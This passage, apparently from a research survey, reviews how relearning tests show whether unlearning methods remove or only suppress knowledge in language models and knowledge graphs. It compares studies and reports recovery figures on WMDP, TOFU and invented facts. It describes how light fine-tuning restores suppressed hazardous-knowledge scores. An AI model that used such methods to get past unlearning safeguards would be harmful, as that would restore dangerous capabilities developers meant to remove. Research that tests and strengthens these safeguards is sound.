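With GraphDPO, an existing unlearning method for knowledge graphs, the MRR on forgotten facts rose by 0.079. The reference's MRR rose by 0.035 under the same training, so the leakage was 0.044, and nearly half of the apparent recovery was inference that any model could have made. Subtracting the reference's rise also changes how the methods compare. With the method Fazel and colleagues designed to withstand continued training, the MRR rose by 0.063, four-fifths of GraphDPO's rise. But the reference's MRR rose by 0.042 under the training used against that method, so the method's leakage was about 0.022, half of GraphDPO's.

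A reference comes from one training run, and another run would give a slightly different one. Fazel and colleagues retrained theirs twice with different random choices. Under the training used against GraphDPO, the three references rose by 0.035, 0.034 and 0.042, so GraphDPO's leakage was between 0.037 and 0.045, depending on the reference. An excess of only a few thousandths would not have been evidence of leakage here. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed. Their excess of 0.630 is much too large to be explained by the seed, but the small changes in their reference, between −0.001 and 0.017, may be noise.

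Leakage in MRR points is hard to interpret without knowing how much retraining removes. Fazel and colleagues therefore also divide it by that amount, which is the original model's score minus the reference's. By this measure, GraphDPO leaked 76 percent of the erased knowledge. A second measure takes the share of its lost score that each model regains, and subtracts the reference's share from the unlearned model's. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. For their own method on a second type of embedding model, the first gives 72 percent and the second 6.6 percent. They rely mainly on the first, because the second also depends on how far each model's score had fallen. If a method pushes the score on forgotten facts below the reference's, its regained score is divided by a larger loss, so its leakage looks smaller.

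How far this applies to language models depends on the facts. Chen and colleagues' TOFU reference stayed at about 0.06 when they trained it on the retain set. For connected facts about real people and events, a retrained language model would probably behave more like the knowledge graph. A tester who assumed that it regains nothing would then mistake inference for failed unlearning.

### Wrecked models and repaired ones

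A model that can no longer answer questions on any subject will fail to relearn in a short test, which looks the same as successful removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) gave eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same brief fine-tuning of five passes over 50 documents from the WMDP forget corpus. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points on the forgotten subjects. The versions made with gradient ascent, gradient difference and a third method regained at most 1.2 points.

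Those three versions' scores on general academic questions had also fallen, from the original model's 66 percent to between 24 and 27 percent, about what guessing gives. After the fine-tuning, the gradient ascent version still scored only 29 percent on general questions. The RMU version had kept a general score of 65 percent throughout, so its gain on the forgotten subjects is much clearer evidence that knowledge returned.

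Three other versions gained almost nothing, at most 0.6 points, because unlearning had barely changed them and they still answered about as well as the original. So in six of the eleven versions, a gain close to zero was no evidence of removal. Testing each version before relearning on the subjects meant to be forgotten shows which ones still had the knowledge, and a test of general ability shows which were badly damaged.

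General ability should be measured again after relearning, because the training may repair it. Ataee and Triantafillou badly damaged Zephyr-7B by applying gradient ascent. Fine-tuning then raised its general score from 26 to 55 percent and its score on the forgotten subjects by 16.5 points. Some of the 16.5-point gain may come from hazardous knowledge still in the weights, and some from the restored ability to understand a question and rule out bad options. WMDP has no retrained reference model, so nobody can say how much of the gain comes from each.

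On TOFU, the reference can show whether recovery reflects retained knowledge or only repaired ability. Chen and colleagues measure a model's remaining ability with a composite score called utility. Gradient ascent left LLaMA-3.2-1B with a utility of 0.199, and one pass over the retain set restored it to 0.598, almost the same as the reference's 0.597. The same pass raised extraction strength on the forgotten authors from 0.086 to 0.284. Repaired ability alone cannot explain that increase, because the reference had almost the same utility but an extraction strength of only 0.063. The knowledge had therefore remained in the weights, hidden by the damage from gradient ascent.

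A badly damaged model can also start below the reference model, which never had the knowledge, so part of its gain only brings it up to the reference's starting level. When the task was to forget 20 authors, gradient ascent reduced utility to zero and extraction strength to 0.033, compared with 0.060 for the reference. After training on the retain set, the excess recovery was 0.360, but the gap between the final scores was 0.333. For badly damaged models, the final gap is the better measure of how much knowledge remained after unlearning, provided that the training has restored their general ability.

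### Relearning more slowly than the reference

Excess recovery can be negative, when the unlearned model gains less than a model that never had the knowledge. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found this with models that generate images. They made one model unlearn the handwritten digit 1 and another unlearn male faces, using several methods for each. They then trained every unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 images of what it had forgotten, and did the same to a reference trained only on the retained images. Their measure is a ratio,

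|p₅₀ − p₀| / |r₅₀ − r₀|,

where p and r are the fractions of generated images that show the forgotten class, for the unlearned model and the reference, and the subscripts count training steps. A value above 1 means that the unlearned model relearned faster than the reference.

For faces, every method scored between 1.33 and 1.53, which suggests that the models still held information about male faces. For digits, the four methods that preserved image quality scored between 0.26 and 0.29, and Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the digit was unlearned. Each score comes from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference between the two datasets is large.

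The conclusion about the digits goes further than the evidence. A model that had lost the digit but was otherwise intact should relearn it about as fast as the reference, because neither would have any information about it. A model that relearns at a quarter of the speed differs from the reference in some other way, and whatever slows it down could also hide a head start. For example, the very small language model that Rosati and colleagues tested relearned slowly only until they rescaled its weights. In the digit experiment, gradient ascent had the lowest score, 0.000, and it had ruined the images. A negative excess satisfies the relative definition for the training that the tester tried, but it doesn't show that the method removed more than retraining would have.

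Expressing the comparison as a ratio is also risky. When Chen and colleagues trained on the retain set alone, their reference changed by −0.001 and the RMU model by 0.307. Mandal and Gottwald's formula would give a recovery 307 times the reference's, and its absolute values would hide that the reference had moved in the opposite direction. Subtracting the reference's change from the RMU model's gives 0.308, a measure that stays stable even when the reference barely changes.

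### When retraining is unaffordable

Mandal and Gottwald report no relearning ratios for their largest model, an image generator trained on more than a million photographs, because training a reference model from scratch would have cost too much. Most testers of large language models cannot afford to train one either.

One way around it is to test facts for which the reference's score is predictable. If the facts are independent of one another and of everything in the relearning data, a model without them can only guess, so chance accuracy can replace the reference's score. Deeb and Roger build their test on this assumption of independence, and they removed overlapping questions from WMDP before using it. They could confirm the assumption for invented birthdays with a never-taught model. The assumption is harder to check for facts from pretraining, such as when the WHO was founded, because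 every available model may already know them. For those facts, it rests largely on the tester's judgment. The assumption would fail completely for connected knowledge like the graph of Fazel and colleagues.

A tester can also teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then make it unlearn them. The reference then takes little compute to produce, as on TOFU, but the result may overstate how well the unlearning method works. With gradient difference and with a method that trains the model on wrong answers, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates below 35 percent on the invented birthdays but at least 88 percent on facts from pretraining. A method that passes on invented facts therefore still has to be tested on facts from pretraining.

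Someone who only wants to know which of two methods resists relearning better can do without a reference. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) rescales each model's recovery to the room it had to recover:

y = (p − p₀) / (p_orig − p₀),

where p is the average probability of the forgotten answers during relearning, p₀ is its value just after unlearning and p_orig its value in the original model. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means a full return. The paper trains each unlearned model for 64 steps on 40 of TOFU's 400 forgotten examples, measures y at eight points along the way, and takes the average height of the curve. In three runs, a variant of NPO scored 0.310, 0.352 and 0.324, and the same method with an added loss term scored 0.241, 0.218 and 0.224. The added term helped every time.

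We cannot conclude from these scores that either method removed anything. The paper measures recovery on 400 examples that include the 40 used for training, so teaching the model those 40 afresh could by itself produce a y of about 0.1. A model without the knowledge might gain more by learning from the 40 how to answer the others, but we don't know how much more because the paper did not test such a model.

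## Testing by fine-tuning on some forgotten facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger split the forgotten facts into two groups, fine-tune the model on one and ask it about the other, so that they don't reteach the facts they ask about. If nothing in the first group helps in guessing the facts in the second, the model can only get the second group right by using what its weights still hold. Deeb and Roger call this test retraining on T (RTT), where T is the training group and V (for validation) is the held-out group.

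### The procedure

One of their datasets, Years, lists major events of the 20th century. It includes the accession of King Juan Carlos I of Spain in 1975 and the release of the arcade game Pac-Man in 1980. With facts like these, the test has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that do not help in guessing one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them, using a retain set to protect the model's other knowledge.
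3. Divide the facts into T and V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, and do the same to the original model for comparison.
5. Ask both models about V.

Suppose the Pac-Man question is in T, the group used for fine-tuning, and the question about Juan Carlos is in V, the group used for testing. Fine-tuning on the Pac-Man question trains the model to answer questions about dates, but doesn't reveal when Juan Carlos took the throne. If unlearning only made the model avoid giving correct dates, training on T should reduce that avoidance. The effect can carry over to V because both groups went through the same unlearning. If unlearning removed the date, the model has to guess among 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. On 157 such questions, guessing gives 39 right answers on average, and 50 or more about 3 percent of the time.

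Because the facts are independent, the tester can also train much more heavily, on hundreds of facts for several passes, without supplying any of the answers in V.

Deeb and Roger describe the developer's task as finding the unlearning procedure U that minimizes

max over attacks of E[accuracy on V of Attack_T(U(θ))].

Here U(θ) is the weights after unlearning both T and V, Attack_T is any way of changing those weights that uses only the facts in T, and E is the average over splits. RTT is one such attack, so its result is a lower bound on the maximum.

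### Four sets of facts

Facts that suit this test are hard to find, and Deeb and Roger built four datasets with different weaknesses. The Years dataset is close to ideal, because the model learned the dates in pretraining and can rarely infer one date from another. For a second dataset, they sorted the subjects of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, into ten categories with little overlap. They put four categories in T and one in V, and used the other five as the retain set.

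WMDP-Deduped is closest to the intended use of unlearning. The original WMDP has many questions that depend on the same fact, and others that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns. Deeb and Roger filtered both kinds out of the 3,260 questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. Their filter was so strict that only 785 questions remained, and they say most of the discarded ones would have been fine.

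The fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random years of birth, such as "Aidan Li" with 1965. The facts are independent of one another because the years are random, but they aren't in any model's weights to begin with, so Deeb and Roger first had to add them by fine-tuning.

They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 facts, put four parts (628 facts) in T and the fifth in V, and averaged the results over two choices of V. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method they call random incorrect answer (RIA), which trains the model on a false statement for every wrong option, such as the claim that Juan Carlos became king in 1971. For the main results, they set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5 percent of its original value.

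The unlearning data was plain sentences, while the retraining data and the final questions were multiple choice. A method therefore had to affect the model's knowledge of the fact, not just its responses in one format. The researchers retrained the model on T at six learning rates, with six passes over T at each, and kept the best result.

### Facts from pretraining come back

On Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent. RMU and gradient difference had clearly lowered the model's accuracy before the retraining, so with these methods most of the knowledge had been suppressed and then came back. RIA had lowered accuracy less, so part of its high recovery rate reflects knowledge the model still showed after unlearning.

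The 5 percent limit might have made the methods less effective, so Deeb and Roger also unlearned more aggressively. They applied RMU to the Years facts so strongly that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25 percent, the level of guessing. Retraining on T still restored much of the accuracy on V. Methods with no retain loss also often failed to prevent recovery.

The result also held for models other than the ones the researchers had unlearned themselves. They ran the test on the version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had unlearned and released, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. They also tested RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After they searched a wider range of training settings, the fine-tuned RepNoise model did as well on V as the fine-tuned original model.

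### Facts taught by fine-tuning are easier to remove

The results differed on Random Birthdays, where RMU still had a high recovery rate but gradient difference and RIA had rates below 35 percent. A rate of 35 percent is only about 13 percent after correction for chance, because a model that has learned the birthdays answers nearly all of them correctly.

The never-taught control scored at most 31.2 percent, which supports the view that these facts are independent. This result does not explain why two methods that failed on real dates did so well on invented ones.

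Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*. If a model learned facts by fine-tuning, restoring its earlier weights removes those facts without losing any knowledge from pretraining. This isn't possible for facts learned in pretraining, because the model learned them along with everything else and has no earlier state that lacks only those facts. Under certain assumptions about how different pieces of knowledge are connected, Chew, Lu and colleagues prove that a model can't forget such facts to a given degree without losing some other knowledge.

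Chew and colleagues compared the two kinds of knowledge in models that process both images and text. They matched real faces with synthetic ones and real landmarks with fictitious ones, taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning, and then applied NPO with identical settings for both. Accuracy on the invented items collapsed within the first pass, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. The experiment supports the explanation but does not repeat the test, because it measured how fast the answers disappeared and not whether retraining would bring them back.

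*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) provides similar evidence from language models by comparing ordinary unlearning methods with knowledge editing, which is designed to change individual facts stored in a model. The unlearning methods seemed to work better on knowledge from fine-tuning, and the editing methods on knowledge from pretraining.

This is a problem for benchmarks that use freshly taught facts. TOFU does so by design, and *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for image-and-text models, points out that MUSE also tests only knowledge gained through fine-tuning. A method could do well on either by undoing a recent, shallow change to the weights, which isn't possible for facts learned in pretraining. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove pretrained knowledge. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't remove fine-tuned facts is unlikely to remove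 pretrained ones, which are harder to remove.

The contrast is less well supported than the 88 percent result, because Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of freshly taught facts, Random Birthdays, and its result was fragile. An early version accidentally repeated a few names with different birth years, and on that version retraining did recover the unlearned birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result for gradient difference and RIA reversed.

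Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the same four datasets in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, with mixed results. On Zephyr-7B the contrast appeared again. After gradient difference and retraining, accuracy on the birthdays was 46.5 percent, about half of the original 96.1 percent, while accuracy on Years was 58.9 percent, slightly above the original 56.3. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, gradient difference lowered accuracy on the birthdays only to 64.9 percent, so the 80.2 percent after retraining is weak evidence about removal. Gradient ascent, however, lowered it to 23.5 percent, and retraining raised it to 87.2. Freshly taught facts may be easier to remove on average, but some methods still only suppress them.

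### A check with knowledge known to be present

To see whether RTT would find hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger constructed a model in which they knew it was still there.

They taught a model the random birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98 percent correctly. Then they froze that half and applied gradient difference to the second half. The weights that had learned the birthdays could not change, so this training could only hide the knowledge. They used other invented people's birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving those of others.

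After this treatment, the model correctly answered 35 percent of the questions about the forgotten birthdays and 82 percent of those about the retained ones. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83 percent. Corrected for guessing, the share of the original knowledge that the model could recall rose from about 14 to 79 percent. Hiding the birthdays had required an extensive search of settings and repeated attempts, but the retraining worked without either.

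The check used the same kind of facts and the same unlearning method as one of the low results on Random Birthdays, so it makes it less likely that RTT missed many hidden birthdays there. But the model was artificial, and Deeb and Roger caution that knowledge hidden in more natural ways might behave differently.

### Leakage between the two groups

The opposite error is to report recovery when the model has only learned to guess better. This can happen even with invented facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the test questions rose significantly, although it had never seen their answers.

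Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the questions. A language model wrote TOFU's biographies, and the facts it invented probably follow patterns that another model can learn. The random birth years have no such patterns. Invented facts are therefore suitable for this test only if fine-tuning on T does not improve a never-taught model's accuracy on the other facts, and a tester should check this.

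For facts from pretraining, the control is usually impossible, and the wording of the questions needs closer inspection. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, examined 28 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Retraining had raised accuracy on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21, but in only one of the other seven. The numbers are small, but a model could easily learn from T that long, specific answers tend to be right. Years is less exposed to this problem because every option is a year.

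Leakage is unavoidable for skills. Fine-tuning any capable model on half of a set of programming exercises would improve its performance on the other half, whether or not unlearning had worked.

### Facts hidden separately

RTT relies on the idea that undoing the suppression of some facts will undo it for the rest. Deeb and Roger worry that each fact may be hidden in a different part of the model, in which case retraining might recover the facts in T and leave those in V hidden.

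Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, deliberately produced a limited form of this. They divided WMDP questions into three groups, A, B and C, and trained a model to forget them in stages. The model first had to forget A while keeping B and C, then forget A and B while keeping C, and finally forget all three. They aimed to build several separate suppression mechanisms, so that retraining on C would not switch off the one that covers only A.

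With ordinary RMU on Zephyr-7B, retraining on the questions in C brought accuracy on A to 43 percent. With the staged version of RMU, accuracy reached only 26 percent, about the level of guessing. But when Qian and colleagues retrained the staged model on ordinary text instead, accuracy on A rose to 36 percent with text about the subject matter of C and to 44 percent with text about that of B. Text may teach the model more than quiz questions do, so part of the difference could be new learning. Even so, the quiz-based result alone would have been poor evidence that the facts in A were gone.

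Choosing T at random from all the facts gives some protection, because T then includes facts from every group and retraining can act on each mechanism. It would not help if every fact were hidden by a separate mechanism.

### The format of the questions

Qian and colleagues' results also show that the format of the retraining data matters. Retraining on text instead of questions raised the recovered accuracy of ordinary RMU models by about 5 points on average, but made less difference to models unlearned with a variant of NPO. Deeb and Roger had compared several formats and found that multiple-choice questions worked best when the training loss covered the question, the letter and the answer. Since the best format seems to depend on the unlearning method, a tester who tries only one format may underestimate how much knowledge remains in the model.

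The conclusion can also depend on how answers are scored. A program can take the model's answer to be either the most probable letter (A, B, C or D) or the option whose full text has the highest average probability per token. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and scored them both ways on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The models tended to regain the original model's accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, and the gap was especially clear for NPO. So a model may recover the ability to pick the right option without becoming equally likely to state the answer itself.

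### Newer methods and models

Several groups have since used the test on other methods. The table shows results for Years, where leakage is least likely. Scores are the percentage of questions about V answered correctly, and guessing would give 25. The original models were scored before any retraining. Retraining can also improve a model's handling of the questions, which may explain why some scores are higher than the original model's.

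| Source and model | Unlearning method | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Gradient ascent | 63.2 | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| | Gradient difference | 63.2 | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| | RMU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 68.3 |
| | RIA | 63.2 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| | NPO | 63.2 | 26.5 | 67.7 |
| | Block re-insertion | 63.2 | 25.9 | 36.0 |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
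| | CIR with a loss on activations | 68.4 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| | The same plus minor-component unlearning | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

Deeb and Roger's finding clearly holds for the older methods. Gradient difference, RMU, RIA and NPO all appeared to work, but retraining restored accuracy to roughly its original level. Apparent exceptions on other datasets need to be checked for damage to the model. After NPO on MMLU, for instance, retraining restored accuracy to only 38.8 percent, but that model also scored zero on separate tests of reasoning and factual knowledge.

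The three newer methods in the table did much better, and they were tested on facts from pretraining. Block re-insertion, proposed by Guo and colleagues, unlearns a few groups of layers at a time inside an otherwise untouched copy of the original model. CIR, from Sondej and Yang, removes from each weight update the patterns that many different texts share. Minor-component unlearning, proposed in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applies a similar filter to the loss. With the full combination that includes minor-component unlearning, the model scored 30.9 percent on Years after retraining, 31.6 percent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and 26.4 percent on its biosecurity questions. Its general score on MMLU stayed within 1.3 points of the original 65.1. Adding minor-component unlearning to the combination's other two parts also reduced recovery on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

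Sondej and Yang think the 5 percent allowance explains why Deeb and Roger found almost no lasting removal. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded accuracy on WMDP when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 percent, then continued unlearning. Retraining brought accuracy back up to that level at most, so the model could regain only what it had lost after it was noticeably damaged. The two limits are not directly comparable, since Deeb and Roger's applied to accuracy and this one to loss. A stricter limit would not have helped the older methods, though. When Sondej and Yang held gradient difference and another existing method to 0.1 percent, neither lowered accuracy by more than about one point.

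Some papers have changed the split. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) fine-tunes on only 10 or 30 percent of the forgotten facts and tests the rest. With 10 percent, accuracy on the remaining facts rose from zero to more than 60 percent in the most extreme case, so the test can expose suppression even with a small T. *RepSelect* (2026) divides its WMDP questions equally between T and V and measures the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. This can detect a partial return of knowledge too weak to change which option the model picks.

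The good results for the newer methods are less certain than the bad results for the older ones, because a stronger attack might still recover the knowledge. The researchers who proposed each new method also chose the retraining used to attack it. For block re-insertion, the outcome also depended heavily on the method's settings. Guo and colleagues tried twelve combinations on Years, and accuracy after retraining ranged from 15.2 to 50.0 percent. The models in the table have about eight billion weights.

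## Testing by ordinary further training

Retraining on some of the forgotten facts takes deliberate effort because someone has to collect them first. Developers and their customers fine-tune models for many other reasons, such as adding a skill or changing the tone of the replies, and their data normally contains none of the forgotten answers. If that kind of training restores forgotten knowledge, unlearning can fail without anyone attacking the model. Such benign relearning also occurs in image classifiers and in the knowledge graphs of Fazel and colleagues. Passing a test that uses ordinary training is weaker evidence of removal than passing one that retrains on forgotten facts, but failing it is more worrying.

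### Text that leaves out the answer

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, were the first to systematically study benign relearning in language models. In one design, they split the forget set by keyword so that every passage containing the answer was in one part, then trained the unlearned model only on material from the other.

One test used Phi-1.5, a small model that had learned about TOFU's fictitious authors and then unlearned ten of them by gradient ascent. For each author, the test trained the model further on questions and answers that mentioned only one book, then asked it for the author's other titles. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, for example, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When asked what he had written besides the first, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of training on material that left out the second book, it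 answered *Le Petit Sultan*.

Across the ten authors, this worked 40 percent of the time after 30 steps but 20 percent after 60. With longer training, the model began to imitate its new data, and after 48 steps it credited Al-Kuwaiti with "Promise by the River Algiers". A version of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU produced none of the missing titles after the same training, so the recovered titles must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

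Hu and colleagues did much the same with the Harry Potter novels, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, their unlearned Llama-2 model had answered "Emily". It answered "Hermione Granger" after 400 training steps on the remaining sentences, and it answered "Dolores Umbridge" after 1,600. In both experiments, the success rate exceeded 70 percent after brief unlearning and fell with longer unlearning.

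In the second design, the training text came from outside the forget set. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write general background based on public articles, and filtered out any passage that contained an answer. GPT-4 also gave each of the models' written answers to 70 questions a score from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Versions unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO averaged between 1.00 and 1.67, and training on the background text raised all three averages to between 5.08 and 5.20.

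The size of that recovery is hard to interpret. Background on a subject can help a capable model work out an answer that the text does not contain, and there was no control to measure how much it helped here. GPT-4 may also have graded fluent wrong answers higher than the gibberish that the unlearned models often produced.

A test with copyrighted text did include a control. Hu and colleagues made a Llama-2 model memorize eight paragraphs of the fifth Harry Potter novel, used unlearning to remove them, and then trained the model on general facts about the three main characters. After this training, the model could complete some of the passages word for word. The control was a model that had never memorized the paragraphs. Its overlap with the true wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.145 before training on the same facts and 0.141 afterwards, so the facts alone did not teach it the wording.

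To see why related text might work, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony". They made it unlearn the lists, then retrained it on portions that ended at "Anthony". The model recovered "Mark" more easily when the original lists had contained the pair more often. With one occurrence, "Mark" never came back. After 17 steps of retraining, it came back in 23 percent of cases with three occurrences, 97 percent with five and 100 percent with seven.

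### Ten examples can be enough

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, examined how little data is needed to recover the knowledge. They tested three versions of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. One had unlearned the subject with RMU and another with NPO plus a retain loss. The third had been trained to refuse questions on the subject with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training. The original model scored 64.4 percent.

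| Version | Before further training | After 10 retain-set examples | After 5 forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.0 | 57.3 |

After training on ten examples from the retain set, the RMU model regained 93 percent of the original score and the NPO model 70 percent, corrected for chance. The retain set consists of general biology, and ten examples cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialized questions. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered fully.

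For the NPO and DPO models, Łucki and colleagues had turned the training examples into multiple-choice questions like those in the test. Training on this format could explain part of a gain, but probably not much, because the NPO model already scored 52 percent on MMLU, which is also multiple choice.

Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not fundamentally different from safety training, because both leave the knowledge in place, where a little fine-tuning can expose it. NPO was the most resistant of the three methods, but it had also reduced the model's general ability more than RMU had.

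### Shared subject or shared sentence structure

Most of the training data in these experiments shared a subject with the forgotten material. In *BLUR*, a benchmark from the same group as the first study, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested whether closer subjects cause more recovery. For Harry Potter, they retrained the model on text about Harry himself, text about wizards and magic in general, and *Lorem ipsum*, the meaningless filler used in page layouts. They measured how much of the original model's answer reappeared in the retrained model's, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

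After gradient ascent, the overlap was 0.291. Further training on text about Harry raised it to 0.491 and text about wizards raised it to 0.348, while filler left it almost unchanged at 0.292. The order was the same on WMDP. But on a third dataset, with questions about real celebrities, text about car brands restored the NPO model's answers slightly better (0.259) than text about films and celebrities (0.247).

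Yoon and colleagues found a flaw in the comparison. The three texts differed in length and the model trained on each for one pass, so longer texts gave it more training steps. The model's recovery also rose and fell during training, so the score at the end of the pass could miss the peak. When they trained the model on each text for the same number of steps and took the best score, the related text lost most of its advantage. On Harry Potter, even filler did about as well as the other two texts.

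They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the subject, and used TOFU to separate the two effects. They made a Llama-2 model forget ten authors, then tested whether it could give each author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. For Kuwait City and 08/09/1956, the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. One training set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded like the test questions. The table shows the percentage of forgotten names that the model gave in full.

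| Training steps | Unlearned model, same authors | Unlearned model, same sentence form | Retrained reference, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Training on data about the same authors restored nothing, even though the data contained their names, but training on data about other authors restored up to 80 percent of the names, none of which appeared in that data. The retrained reference model learned no names from either set, so the recovered names must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

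Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the format of the answers. Nearly all of them begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is" and end with a name. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token in the answer, but it suppresses the shared opening most because that opening recurs in so many examples. When they supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90 percent of the time. Unlearning had mostly stopped the model from starting the sentence. Training on other authors' names restored the opening, and the model then produced the forgotten names again.

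A further test used a Llama-2 model that had been made to unlearn its pretrained knowledge of Harry Potter. Training it on text about Harry barely improved its answers, even though the text contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Training it on questions of the same form about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", sometimes raised its scores to the original level or higher.

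These experiments show that shared form can be enough, but not that it always matters more than subject. TOFU's questions about names are unusually uniform, which favors the effect. Yoon and colleagues measure similarity of form as

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text).

On TOFU, the two training sets scored 0.45 and 0.23 against the forgotten questions, a clear difference. The measure is also used to explain the results on *BLUR*'s texts, but those scores all lie between 0.18 and 0.23, and such small differences only weakly support the explanation.

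In one of their tests on WMDP material, they took a forgotten passage about an enzyme and replaced the words that carried the answers with nonsense, keeping the sentence structure. Training on the altered passage restored almost all of the model's answers after about 24 steps. But the passage still contained the enzyme's abbreviation many times, so here too the subject was partly in place and may have contributed to the recovery.

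Other evidence suggests that recovery depends on the subject of the training text. Hu and colleagues tested a Zephyr model that had undergone unlearning by gradient ascent. Training it on relevant background text in English raised its multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP from 24.7 to 47.8 percent. Similar text in German raised it to 43.8 percent, although German sentences look quite unlike the English articles in the forget set. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how related text could restore knowledge without containing the answers. Training on such text may change the probabilities of responses that express the knowledge more than it changes those of other responses. The account covers only knowledge that a model gained by fine-tuning.

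### Paraphrasing the forget set

If unlearning mostly suppresses a repeated sentence pattern, removing the repetition should make it act more on the facts. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase each question to be forgotten differently before unlearning. For instance, the question about Al-Kuwaiti became a remark that someone born in Kuwait City on that date would later become a known author, followed by "do you know who it was?" They discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning or was too similar to the others.

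After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, training on other authors' names no longer brought back any of the forgotten names. When given the start of the answer, the model produced the right name in 30 percent of cases after 25 steps of unlearning, but in none later on.

Unlearning with paraphrased questions also took fewer steps, so it damaged the model less. On questions about the authors the model was meant to retain, its answers' overlap with the correct ones was 0.405, compared with 0.104 after unlearning with the original questions. Paraphrases from Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

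The robustness result is uncertain because Yoon and colleagues attacked both models with the same training set, whose questions resembled the original forgotten questions but not the paraphrased ones. Rewriting the forget set lowered its similarity to the training set from 0.45 to 0.22, about the level of the data on the same authors that had failed before. By their theory, a fair test would use questions about other authors in the same varied forms as the paraphrases. The failure to complete a supplied answer is better evidence that the names themselves had become less accessible, but it is still a prompting test, which a model can pass without having lost the information.

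### When unrelated data restores nothing

Training on some kinds of unrelated text does not restore the removed knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained their unlearned Zephyr model on gibberish, and its WMDP accuracy rose only from 24.7 to 25.1 percent. On the celebrity questions in *BLUR*, training on filler text lowered the overlap with the original answers for all three unlearning methods tested. For the model unlearned with gradient ascent, it fell from 0.183 to 0.158.

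These negative results do not show that unrelated data is safe. Gibberish gives a model no practice in producing sensible text, and ordinary updates do not use it. A more realistic test uses coherent, useful data unrelated to the forgotten subject.

In 2026, a researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All six had unlearned WMDP's biology material, on which the original model scored 73.2 percent. In the table, ILU is an addition to an existing method, and IDK-AP trains a model to say that it doesn't know.

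| Unlearning method | WMDP biology, before | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
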